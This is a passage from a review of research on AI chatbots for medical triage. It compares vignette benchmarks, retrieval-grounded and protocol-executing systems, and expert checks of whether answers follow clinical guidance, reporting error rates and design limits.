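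The 52% figure is also not comparable with the replication's 17%, because the replication left out the variants. On the four unvaried vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one, or 25%. Even that figure is partly due to chance, since one changed answer among four moves the rate by 25 points. On the asthma vignette without measurements, ChatGPT Health chose C for 15 of the 16 variants, and the unvaried version was the exception.

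### Why the replication's two experiments disagree

An earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, reported in the same paper, seems to contradict the table above. Across 17 new scenarios and five models, patient-style messages with free-text answers scored 70.1%, while exam-style prompts that required a letter answer scored 63.6%. In the replication on the original 60 vignettes, however, patient-style messages with free-text answers scored 3.1 points lower than the exam-style prompt.

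The largest effect came from a new asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format:

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Several differences between the experiments could explain the reversal. Language models wrote the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and some of the patient-style messages left out measurements. That experiment also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) along with the answer format. The replication kept the facts fixed and used no system prompt.

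Scoring probably matters most. When a model must answer with a letter, a program can read the answer directly, but a judge has to convert free text into a letter. In the new asthma case, the models' free-text answers recommended emergency care outright, so they were easy to judge. In the original emergency vignettes, the models recommended emergency care only if a reading or a change in symptoms called for it, and the judges discarded this conditional advice. Free text therefore helps a model's score when its advice is plain and hurts it when the advice is conditional.

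The asthma comparison changed only the form of the answer, so it is good evidence that requiring a model to answer with a letter can make it look dangerous on a case it handles well in prose. It can't show how often this happens, and the replication is better evidence on that, at least for the original benchmark. But the models wrote a new answer for each format, so neither experiment can fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Neither experiment included ChatGPT Health, so they can't establish how that product would have done in free text.

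### Psychiatric emergencies

ChatGPT Health could also display a banner with a suicide crisis line. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot on 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. For one patient who had thought about a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave symptoms alone, and in none when the vignette also included normal laboratory results.

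In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 112 psychiatric vignettes. They too used a programming interface and supplied no corpus, but their system prompt defined four levels of urgency. For each vignette, the chatbots received a single message, typically over 500 words, that contained every fact needed to choose a level.

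The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In many of these trials, the chatbot had noted severe deterioration but chose the lower level because the person had no suicidal intent or wasn't violent. The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. Accuracy was lowest for cases that needed assessment within a week, at 19.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. ChatGPT Health had shown nearly the opposite pattern, with its best results in the middle of the scale.

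Some of those middle cases are hard for clinicians too. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed 63% of the time on average. They agreed less on the middle cases than on the extremes. But the chatbots still did worst at the one-week level when the researchers counted only vignettes with a clear clinical consensus.

The chatbots mostly ranked the cases in the right order but differed in where they set the cut-offs between triage levels. The researchers fitted a correction to each chatbot's cut-offs, then applied it to reworded messages about the same vignettes. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot became worse at detecting emergencies. Triage guidance consists largely of such cut-offs, so grounding chatbots in it might reduce this kind of error.

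In a control run, the researchers removed the definitions and asked the chatbots for one sentence on what to do next and when. The chatbots got 96% of emergencies right, so free text doesn't always produce under-triage. Complete messages and one-sentence answers probably left little room for conditional advice.

The chatbots' stated confidence didn't help identify their errors. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's confidence didn't predict its accuracy either, once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for vignette difficulty. A service therefore shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

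### A product tested against its own pass marks

Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested the Personal Health Assistant, a chatbot from the health company Verily. It ran on GPT-5.4 mini, asked follow-up questions and received details from the patient's medical record, but the paper describes no body of guidance. The researchers all worked for Verily, and they fixed the product's version and the pass marks before the test.

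The cases came from a published book of telephone triage protocols for nurses, which the product was not given. A language model played each patient and disclosed details only when asked. Panels of up to five physicians read each case and conversation without seeing the product's advice, and their most common answer was treated as correct. The product passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below the threshold.

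| Error | Rate (95% confidence interval) | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage of urgent cases | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | Below 5% | Failed |
| Under-triage of non-urgent cases that needed a clinician | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | Below 15% | Failed |
| Over-triage | 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) | Below 30% | Passed |

The over-triage figure combines groups with different rates. The product sent 39% of self-care cases to a clinician but none for immediate care.

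Most of the under-triage occurred in cases where the physicians disagreed. The product missed only three of the 312 urgent cases on which the whole panel agreed, or 1.0%. It missed 25 of the other 94, or about 27%. The product rarely missed an unmistakable emergency, which could be reassuring, but it seems to have lacked caution in borderline cases. A cautious nurse would send a borderline caller to the more urgent service, and ties within the panel went to the higher level for that reason.

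The setting was also favorable because every simulated patient had a record of a medical visit in the past year, which many young adults would not have.

### What written cases can establish

Vignettes are good for comparisons because researchers can change one detail, such as a friend's remark or the form of the answer, and keep everything else the same, which no study of real patients can do. They are much weaker as a source of error rates because case writers choose how many cases are emergencies and how obvious those are. The 52% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed.

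Scenarios with two accepted answers make the rates even harder to interpret. Twelve of the 30 scenarios in the ChatGPT Health test accept either C or D, including a swollen calf after a long journey, which is similar to the earlier DVT example. ChatGPT Health gave an accepted answer in 99.5% of its responses to these scenarios, but a system that always chose C would score 100% without sending anyone to the emergency department. Excluding them leaves scenarios with clear answers, but these covered only two emergency illnesses before the later additions.

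Even a single agreed answer can be disputed. The writers removed the measurements to make the symptom-only vignettes but kept the triage level of the full versions, even though the measurements were some of the evidence of an emergency. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that the asthma case had to be rated D. That is one physician's view against three, but asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

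Real patients also leave things out, misjudge their symptoms and dwell on details that don't matter. For this reason, Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that real-world triage is the decisive test. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound on those in real use, because their vignettes were complete and orderly. Their emergency results don't support that inference. ChatGPT Health under-triaged DKA in 5 of 16 responses with laboratory results and in none of 16 without them, perhaps because some normal results looked reassuring. Missing information can make a model more cautious, and a chatbot can ask for what is missing. Only studies with real users, such as the randomised study from Oxford, can measure the net effect.

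A single-message test can't credit a model for asking questions. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages made more urgent care conditional on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its disposition. This would score conditional advice more fairly and reveal which models never ask questions. It would not show what happens when someone reads "get seen today", stops reading and never checks their ketones.

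These limits also affect how to test grounding. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the ChatGPT Health prompts to a retrieval-based tool for physicians, and it under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies. The two products differ in many ways besides retrieval, so retrieval may not explain the difference in their results. Instructions alone can produce differences of that size. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like an experienced triage clinician and pick from four dispositions, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, up from 74.2% in free text without the instruction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. Each case was run only once, and no model received any guidance. A fair test of a corpus therefore has to keep the model, instructions and answer format the same, and change only whether the model receives the guidance.

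## Experiments that give the model the guidance

Once a system has found the right guideline, the language model can read it and choose the disposition itself ("reading"), or it can answer only the guideline's questions and let ordinary code determine the disposition ("executing").

Reading the guidance works with almost any text, including the NHS condition pages. Executing the guidance requires text already written as questions with dispositions attached, like the nurses' protocols, or someone to convert it into that form. Several experiments have compared one design or the other with the same model without the guidance, and two have compared the designs with each other.

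### Reading summaries of NHS pages

The Alan Turing Institute's prototype, which Chan and colleagues described in August 2025, is a reading system with a corpus of 989 NHS condition pages. To test it, the team gave GPT-4o the full text of a page and a disposition (self-care, urgent primary care or A&E) and asked it to write a message from a patient who would need that disposition. GPT-4o could refuse if the page didn't support the disposition. In one message, a retired teacher who had a hip replacement two weeks ago reports a red, swollen hip and a temperature of 38.5°C, and the right answer is urgent primary care. The full test had 1,000 synthetic messages. A clinician reviewed a sample of them and found them suitable.

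For each message, the search returned summaries of five pages. The model then had to pick a disposition and name the condition, choosing one of the five or "inconclusive". The team built its own model by further training a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 2,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

| Model | Condition, no pages | Condition, five pages | Disposition, no pages | Disposition, five pages |
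|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38% | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| The team's trained version | – | 56% | – | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 27% | 57% | 54% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 56% | 53% | 51% |

The right page was among the five for 76% of messages. By the accuracy formula for retrieval systems, the accuracy when the right page is present is

$$a=\frac{A}{R}=\frac{0.56}{0.76}\approx 0.74$$

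Even with the right page in its input, the team's model failed to name the condition about a quarter of the time. The other models did about as well, and a trained version with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 53%. Since models of such different sizes scored so similarly, the remaining errors probably come less from limited reasoning ability than from messages that fit several pages. For example, a sore hip after surgery could match the pages on hip pain, hip fracture and hip replacement.

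Retrieval helped much less with dispositions. The clearest case is o3-mini, whose condition accuracy more than doubled while its disposition accuracy rose by two points. GPT-4o's disposition accuracy fell by two points, a change too small to support much of a conclusion. Chan and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made the choice of disposition more ambiguous.

There are other likely reasons. A model can recognize that a message sounds urgent without identifying the condition, and it can learn to do this from ordinary medical writing. In the formula, $a$ and $b$ are then close, so finding the right page gains little. The right page also doesn't settle the disposition, because many condition pages, like the DVT page, contain advice at two or three levels of urgency. The test used the same pages to produce messages with different correct answers. The other four summaries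 also give advice, which may be more urgent or less urgent than the right page's. GPT-4o may have had an extra advantage without the pages, since it had written the messages.

The summaries are a further problem. Five full pages made the training examples too long for the team's hardware, at about 75,000 tokens each on average. The team therefore had a language model cut every page by 85%, to three or four sentences on symptoms and what to do next. Search worked better on the summaries than on the full pages, with recall at $k=5$ of 76% against 68%. (The comparison slightly favours the summaries, because for full pages $k$ counted chunks, and several chunks can come from one page.)

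The summaries improved search, but they may have left out details that a triage decision needs. A summary could easily drop risk factors such as recent surgery. GPT-4o wrote the test messages from the full pages, so a message could depend on a detail that the summary had lost. The model was also given only machine-written summaries, not the text that NHS clinicians had approved, so any omission was already a departure from the approved guidance before any patient used the system.

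Accuracy also depended on how the patient described the problem. A third of the test's message types were anxious, with unrelated complaints mixed in, and another third played the symptoms down. These are the results for the team's model in a single run:

| Kind of message | Right condition | Right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52% | 64% |
| Anxious | 62% | 44% |
| Downplayed | 53% | 47% |

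The anxious messages contained more detail, which helped the model find the condition, but the model was much worse at judging how urgent they were. Some of the downplayed messages may have no right answer, because GPT-4o could play down an emergency until nothing in the message pointed to A&E, while the label stayed A&E. A nurse would ask questions, and the prototype can too, but the test scored only the first reply.

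Chan and colleagues also compared their model with s1.1, a model of the same size trained on general reasoning problems. On plain messages, s1.1 underestimated urgency over 40% more often, for example by advising urgent primary care for someone who needed A&E. Training on examples from the task therefore seems to improve safety as well as accuracy, at least in models of this size.

All of these models are now old, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Current models can take in far more text, so researchers would no longer need to shrink the pages. Newer models may well make better use of the guidance, but one experiment with a newer model gives little sign of it. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated phone calls about eye problems, with one language model as the nurse and another as the caller. GPT-5.5 chose the right one of three urgency levels in 75.1% of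 201 calls, but in 67.7% when its instructions included a table of 70 triage rules. It recognised 28 of the 42 emergencies with the table and 27 without it.

The study was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about ten points, so it doesn't show that the table did harm. But the test favoured the table, because the researchers had set the correct answers themselves and revised the rules after looking at the same cases. If GPT-5.5 could make good use of the rules, this test should have shown it.

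The same team had more success with training. They used the table to label 3,000 synthetic calls and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them. Its agreement with the reference rose from 61.7% to 74.1%, and it recognised 29 of the 42 emergencies, up from 4. In one example, a caller reported floaters in one eye after a gas bubble had gone away. The untrained model never asked about recent surgery and rated the call urgent, while the trained model asked about operations in the last six weeks, learned of a procedure for a detached retina and sent the caller to emergency care. Training may have helped by teaching the model which questions to ask, which is hard to learn from a table of rules alone. But it has a serious drawback for a service that wants a fixed corpus, because it stores the guidance in the model's weights.

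### Guidelines and past cases in a Hong Kong hospital

Giving the model guidance to read worked much better in a hospital setting. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) used 236 real triage notes that nurses at a large Hong Kong emergency department wrote in 2023. The task was to assign each case to one of five categories, from critical (treatment at once) to non-urgent (within three hours). Two senior nurses independently chose the correct category from the same information, and a third settled disagreements.

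The system, built on DeepSeek-V3, selected up to two relevant sections of the Hong Kong triage guidelines and searched 3,000 triage notes from 2024 for similar patients. The model then proposed one category from its own assessment of risk, one from the guidelines and one from the past cases, and reconciled the three. Accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 54.2% for the same model without retrieval.

Most of the improvement came from less over-triage. With the five categories merged into three (immediate, urgent and non-urgent), over-triage fell from 28.8% of patients to 12.7%, while under-triage fell only from four patients to three. The type of under-triage also changed, judging by the published figures. Without retrieval, the model correctly rated all 46 immediate patients but put four urgent ones in the non-urgent group. With retrieval, it rated three immediate patients as urgent but put no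 immediate or urgent patients in the non-urgent group. At this hospital, urgent patients typically wait about half an hour and non-urgent patients about four hours, so the errors made with retrieval might cause shorter delays but affect sicker patients.

Wong and Wong also compared the ratings with what happened to the patients afterwards. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the right category. Of 130 patients who turned out to need admission or substantial treatment, the system had rated 124 as urgent or higher, the model without retrieval 122, and the nurses who originally saw the patients 117. Retrieval therefore did little to improve the detection of sick patients, which the model already did well. It mainly reduced overrating of the others. Of 96 patients who turned out not to need such care, the system rated 77 as non-urgent, compared with 66 for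 the model without retrieval.

The researchers also tested one version with only the guidelines and another with only the past cases. Both did better than the model without retrieval, but only the full system was significantly better after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Past cases helped more than guidelines overall, and they helped most in the two middle categories, which made up three-quarters of the patients. The guidelines-only version outperformed all the others in the critical category, where written rules are clearest.

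A corpus of approved guidance would not normally include old triage notes. Nobody had checked the 3,000 notes, and some probably record mistakes. But they show how nurses at that hospital apply rules that leave room for judgement, which is information that written guidance seems to lack. So the 26-point gain overstates what a service could expect from a corpus of guidance alone. The notes also came from nurses who had seen the patient and measured vital signs, and a member of the public typing at home can't provide the same information.

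### Executing a protocol

ALLMTS, the system that Janiszewski and colleagues published in October 2026, executes the guideline. It uses the adult after-hours version of the Schmitt-Thompson protocols and takes as input a short note like those triage nurses write during calls. One test note describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak half an hour ago. She dropped a pan and couldn't move her fingers, but the weakness was gone within five minutes. She has no headache and no trouble with speech or vision. The correct disposition is to go to the emergency department now.

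The system first extracts the main reason for the call and the patient's age and sex, leaving age or sex blank if the note doesn't state it. It uses these to narrow down the 314 protocols, and a similarity search on their titles produces a list of up to 50. A language model then chooses one protocol from the list or answers that none applies. The software restricts the model's output to these options, so it can't invent a protocol. If two protocols fit, the model should prefer the one for the more specific part of the body, unless the other covers a life-threatening condition.

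Next, the model answers every question in the chosen protocol. For each disposition it receives a form with the wording of the questions locked, and it can fill in only true or false. Many questions have several parts. One asks about vomiting and whether the vomit contains red blood or black material like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The model judges the parts, and code combines them:

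$$\text{answer}=(\text{vomiting})\land(\text{blood or black material})\land\lnot(\text{a few streaks, only once})$$

Code also chooses the disposition. Let $j=1$ stand for the most urgent disposition, $j=2$ for the next, and so on, and let $a_{j,i}$ be the answer to question $i$ at level $j$. The system recommends level

$$j^{*}=\min\{\,j : a_{j,i}=\text{true for some } i\,\}$$

This is the nurses' rule that the first yes determines the disposition. For the woman with the weak arm, the answer should be no to a question about weakness that is still present and yes to one about sudden weakness that has since gone. Because that yes determines the disposition, the model does not judge whether she sounds fine now.

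Some questions direct the nurse to another protocol, for example from rash to hives. If the first question answered yes is one of these, the system switches to the linked protocol and starts at its first question. It can switch up to five times, and it keeps a list of the protocols it has used to avoid loops. The output includes every answer and switch, so a nurse can find the question that determined the outcome.

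The rule makes some demands on the model. A single false yes near the top of the protocol is enough to cause over-triage, whatever the other answers are. If $n$ questions come before the one that should decide the case, and the model wrongly answers yes to each with probability $f$, the chance of over-triage is

$$1-(1-f)^{n}$$

assuming that the errors are independent. With 30 questions and an error rate of only 0.5%, that comes to 14%. In the other direction, a false no matters only on the question that should have decided the case, but there it can be dangerous, because the code simply moves on to less urgent questions.

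### What the fixed rule adds

Janiszewski and colleagues tested ALLMTS on 566 written scenarios with 14 possible dispositions. They also ran the same model, GPT-5.2, in three other ways. The bare model received only the list of dispositions and their definitions. A second version also had to search the web for triage guidelines before answering. A third version was a reading system, because it received the full text of the protocol that ALLMTS's selection step had chosen and picked the disposition itself.

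| Version | Correct disposition | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Reads the chosen protocol | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Having the right protocol to read accounts for 43 of the 48 points between the bare model and ALLMTS. Web search added only three points, so it matters a great deal which guidance the model gets. Executing the protocol added the last five points. When the researchers merged the 14 dispositions into five broad levels of urgency, this advantage shrank to two points (96% against 94%), so part of the benefit of executing the protocol was in fine distinctions that may not change much for the patient.

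Executing the protocol also made the results somewhat steadier. When both versions were run ten times on the same 50 scenarios and scored on the five broad levels, ALLMTS got 47 scenarios right in all ten runs and the reading version got 43. In nine cases in the full test, ALLMTS reached the end of the protocol without answering yes to any question and gave no disposition. The researchers counted these as under-triage, which seems fair for a system meant to give advice.

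The 90% for reading is far above the Turing prototype's 51%, even though the prototype had only three dispositions to choose from. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiments differed in the model, the search and the test cases, among other things. They also used different kinds of guidance, which is relevant to anyone choosing a corpus. Unlike a summary of a condition page, a protocol lays out the decision, even for a model that only reads it.

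The fixed rule made a larger difference in lung cancer treatment. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small open models could decide which of nine treatment pathways a guideline prescribes for a patient. The models received the patient's details in structured form, including the correct stage of the cancer. They agreed with the doctors' treatment plans in 38.3% of cases when given only the names of the pathways, and in 59.5% when also given the guideline's rules for who enters each pathway. Code applying the rules to the same details reached 79.9%.

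Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help (58.3%), and adding worked examples lowered the score to 35.4%. The model scored close to the code on cancers that hadn't spread (69.2% against 73.5%) but far below it on cancers that had (49.1% against 86.8%). Larger models would probably follow the rules better, as GPT-5.2 did with the triage protocols. On a different set of multiple-choice questions about guidelines, the rule-based system led by less than half a point, so running the rules as code doesn't always help much.

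Lu and colleagues also tested the rules with worse input. The code picked the right pathway 67.0% of the time when details were in fixed fields, but 24.7% of the time when the same rules had to work from a free-text profile and the model's own guess at the stage. A fixed rule prevents the guideline from being misapplied, but it will apply the guideline just as strictly when the patient description is wrong.

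Someone also has to write the rules. For the cancer guidelines, two language models drafted the code and the researchers checked it before the test. The eye-care team compiled its own table of 70 rules, which no independent clinician validated. If a service converted the NHS pages into rules, a mistake in the conversion would be another form of drift, and the system would repeat it for every patient the faulty rule applied to. But clinicians could review the converted rules once, in advance, which they can't do with a model's reading of a page.

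### Following a flowchart in conversation

The system in *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* talks to the patient, which is closer to what a public service would need than ALLMTS, which starts from a finished note. Its corpus is 100 flowcharts from a family medical guide the American Medical Association published in 2011. The patient gives their age, sex and main concern, a search finds the ten closest flowcharts, and a language model chooses one of them. The system then goes through the flowchart's yes-or-no questions in the chat.

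The researchers tested the two halves separately, with synthetic patients. The system chose the right flowchart for 84.7% of opening messages, and the right one was among the top three search results for 95.3%. Some errors were alarming. When a 12-year-old girl described an uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her a bit anxious, the system chose the anxiety flowchart over the chest pain one. The researchers propose showing patients the top three flowcharts as well as the recommended one. That would catch some mistakes, but it would leave the choice of protocol to patients, who usually lack the medical knowledge to make it.

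In the second half of the test, the system handled 99.1% of patients' replies acceptably. This figure includes replies it misread but marked as uncertain, since it would then check with the patient. The system marked about three-quarters of vague replies as uncertain, and it made a confident error in only 0.3% of cases. Marking replies as uncertain is better than treating every unclear or missing finding as a no.

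The two halves together would be less accurate than either figure suggests. If a patient answers five questions, the chance of choosing the right flowchart and making no wrong turn is about

$$0.847\times 0.991^{5}\approx 0.81$$

The researchers didn't measure how often the final advice would be correct, and this result doesn't estimate it, because a patient on the wrong flowchart may still get the right advice. They also built the replies around single questions, whereas a real patient may contradict an earlier answer or mention something alarming that the current question doesn't cover.

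If no flowchart fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical attention, because it has no authority to advise on complaints outside its corpus. This default is sensible and safer than an answer from the model's own knowledge, but it doesn't tell the patient how soon to go. Someone with crushing pain would get the same message as someone with an odd rash.

The test also can't show how well this rule works, because the researchers generated every opening message from one of the 100 flowcharts. A right flowchart always existed, so every abstention was an error. The system sometimes abstained anyway. A 75-year-old man who coughed after meals and thought he was inhaling his food got "no flowchart available", even though the corpus has a flowchart for difficulty swallowing. To test whether the system abstains when it should, researchers would have to remove flowcharts from the corpus and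 then give it the complaints they covered.

### How far the 95% carries over

The best result among these experiments is ALLMTS's 95%, but there are good reasons to expect less in practice. The company that owns the protocols also wrote the 566 scenarios, each built to test a single question in a single protocol. A language model drafted them, and two nurse editors checked them and revised or dropped any they disagreed on. Each case therefore includes the deciding fact and has a clear answer in the protocol. Five expert nurses got 94.4% on the 50 scenarios that the company made public, so the cases were not very hard for people who know the protocols. ALLMTS's developers were also a software partner of the company.

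Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular to test a system built around certain guidelines on cases written for those guidelines. The test is still useful to a service that has adopted the protocols, because it measures fairly directly whether the software follows them. It can't show that the advice is right for the patient. The same limit applies to the bare model's 47%. Most of its errors were dispositions more urgent than the protocol's, and a doctor might have defended some of them.

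The second objection is to ALLMTS's assumption that anything the note doesn't mention is absent. The assumption does little harm in these scenarios, because they include the information needed to answer the deciding question and often list the symptoms that the patient denied. A first message from a member of the public is rarely as complete.

The researchers tested ALLMTS, which scores 95% on its own scenarios, on two sets of outside vignettes. They left out children's cases, which the adult protocols don't cover. Accuracy was 41% on 43 vignettes that Levine and colleagues had used to test GPT-3 in 2023, and 58% on 37 of the 45 vignettes from the 2015 symptom checker study. The symptom checkers in that study averaged 57% on all 45, so ALLMTS did about as well as they had on roughly the same cases.

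Clinical experts told the researchers that the outside vignettes gave too little detail, and that the protocols would have required a clarifying question. This probably explains much of the result, but it is a weak defence of a system meant for the public, whose messages often give even less detail. The planned version that asks about missing findings would address the problem, but its developers haven't yet reported results.

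ALLMTS made different kinds of errors on the two sets. On the Levine vignettes, over half of the errors were cases in which it found no "yes" answer and so gave no disposition. Because the researchers count a missing disposition as under-triage, these cases must make up most of the 34% under-triage on that set. On the 2015 vignettes, under-triage was 29%, and most of the errors were definite dispositions at the wrong level. A service can send a case without a disposition to a nurse, but when the disposition is definite and wrong, the service cannot tell from the output that a question went unasked.

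## Expert checks of whether answers match their sources

A system can give the correct disposition even if it guessed, left out a warning or added advice that isn't in its guidance. To check whether it followed the guidance, someone has to compare each statement in the answer with the sources. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, did this on an unusually large scale, with 18 medical experts making 80,502 judgements. Both models in the study made more factual errors with retrieval than without it.

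### A search through millions of documents

Kim's team used 100 questions patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. The corpus combined 23.9 million articles from the research database PubMed with Wikipedia, medical textbooks, a clinical reference work and 723,000 passages from guidelines. With retrieval, each model received 16 passages per question.

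The experts scored three stages: what the search found, what the model cited and what the answer contained. They judged the search against a list of must-have statements, the facts that a good answer has to include. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, even partly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant, and overall the passages covered only a third of the must-have statements.

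The models then selected poorly from the retrieved passages. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages, but most of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant. Llama cited only 28% of the relevant ones. More than a third of Llama's references weren't among the retrieved passages, and the team couldn't verify the existence of 77% of these unretrieved references.

The share of finished answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and by one point for Llama. Coverage of the must-have statements hardly changed for GPT-4o but fell by 5.4 points for Llama.

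The six-point drop is a net change of 12 answers out of 200, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. The experts also agreed least about factual accuracy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), compared with 0.76 for the relevance of passages, 0.74 for completeness and 0.93 for tracing citations to passages. There is strong evidence that the search worked badly but fairly weak evidence that retrieval made the answers less accurate, so it is safer to conclude only that retrieval from this corpus didn't help.

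Some of the errors clearly came from the corpus. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at once, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved drug studies had used that dose. A corpus of approved advice for patients would contain neither source. Another error could happen with almost any corpus. When a patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the flu season instead of the illness.

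### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a small model on the experts' relevance labels to filter out irrelevant passages. They also had the answering model reason through the question first, then used that reasoning as the search query. On one set of exam questions, searching this way raised the share of passages that the filter rated relevant from 13% to 32%.

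Neither remedy helped consistently on its own. Together, they raised Llama's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice exam questions by 1 to 12 points over its accuracy without retrieval, using the best setting for each set. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on the other three, where it already did well. The experts didn't review new answers to the patients' questions, so it isn't known whether the remedies would help there.

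Both remedies carry risks for triage. The trained filter kept only 66% of the relevant passages, and GPT-4o, used as an untrained filter, kept 32%. A discarded passage could be the one with the red flag. Rewriting the query this way also adds the model's guess at the diagnosis to the search, so if the model mistakes a blood clot for a muscle strain, it will search for pages about strains.

### Answers from a small set of guidelines

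Studies with narrower corpora mostly report much better results. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a system on 300 guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Seven NHS clinicians marked its answers to 70 questions as complete, partial or wrong. The system scored 98.7% with GPT-4.1 and 96.6% with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. No clinician marked any answer as wrong.

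The paper also reports that GPT-4.1 gave 67% fewer unsafe answers than o4-mini when both used retrieval. On average, each clinician marked three of o4-mini's 70 answers as unsafe and one of GPT-4.1's. The clinicians didn't rate any answers written without retrieval, so their ratings don't measure how much retrieval helped.

Lewis and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval on an automated measure they call faithfulness, which tests whether the guideline text supports each claim. The score for o4-mini rose from 34.8% without retrieval to 99.5% with it. A true claim that the guidelines don't support still lowers the score, so the 34.8% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's claims without retrieval were false.

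In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested the same five models with and without passages from a German guideline on mouth cancer, which gives a better estimate of what retrieval adds. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answers to 50 questions with reference answers from the guideline. Hallucinations, meaning invented details or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, appeared in 42% of answers without the passages and 4% with them. The rate fell for all five models. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, but the gains for the two strongest models were not statistically significant.

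The team had planned for three surgeons to rate the answers without knowing which came from retrieval. Software removed the citations from every answer, but the surgeons could still tell which answers came from retrieval 98.5% of the time. They agreed closely with one another (0.96 for accuracy in the original round, where 1 is perfect), but this could reflect a shared expectation that retrieval would do better. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the automated judge, which agreed well with the surgeons, may share any bias they had.

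The size of the fall in hallucinations is also uncertain. In the original round of ratings, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1% to 10% of answers from four models without the guideline, and in 7% of answers from a custom version of ChatGPT that had it. In the later automated check, the rates for the same four models without the guideline were 26% to 64%. Such a large gap suggests that the standard for a hallucination changed between rounds. Retrieval probably reduced departures from the guideline, but the tenfold reduction depends heavily on how the automated check defined hallucinations.

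A narrow corpus doesn't guarantee good results. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, used two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed neck arteries. Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%, but the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached only 70.6%, with 10.6% wrong. Two specialists, one of whom had helped write the questions, rated the answers separately and then settled their differences.

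Vach and colleagues traced 80% of the wrong answers to retrieval. The search mixed up two artery procedures, surgery and stenting, and couldn't use tables that text extraction had made unreadable. In a separate test, a simple keyword search found the right passage more often than the embedding model they had used (82% against 75%). The NICE system combined both kinds of search, split documents at their headings and reranked the results, which may explain part of its advantage.

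### Why the results disagree

| Study | Corpus | Questions | Search result | Answers without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Tens of millions of documents and passages | 100 from patients, 100 exam-style | A relevant passage in the top 16 for 69% of questions | No factual error: 68% and 62% (GPT-4o) |
| Lewis and colleagues | 300 guidelines | 70 written from single guidelines | The right passage in the top 10 for 99% of machine-written queries | Clinicians' score: not tested and 98.7% (GPT-4.1) |
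| Vollmer and colleagues | One guideline | 50 written from the guideline | The right passage in the top 5 for 92% of questions | No hallucination: 58% and 96% (five models) |
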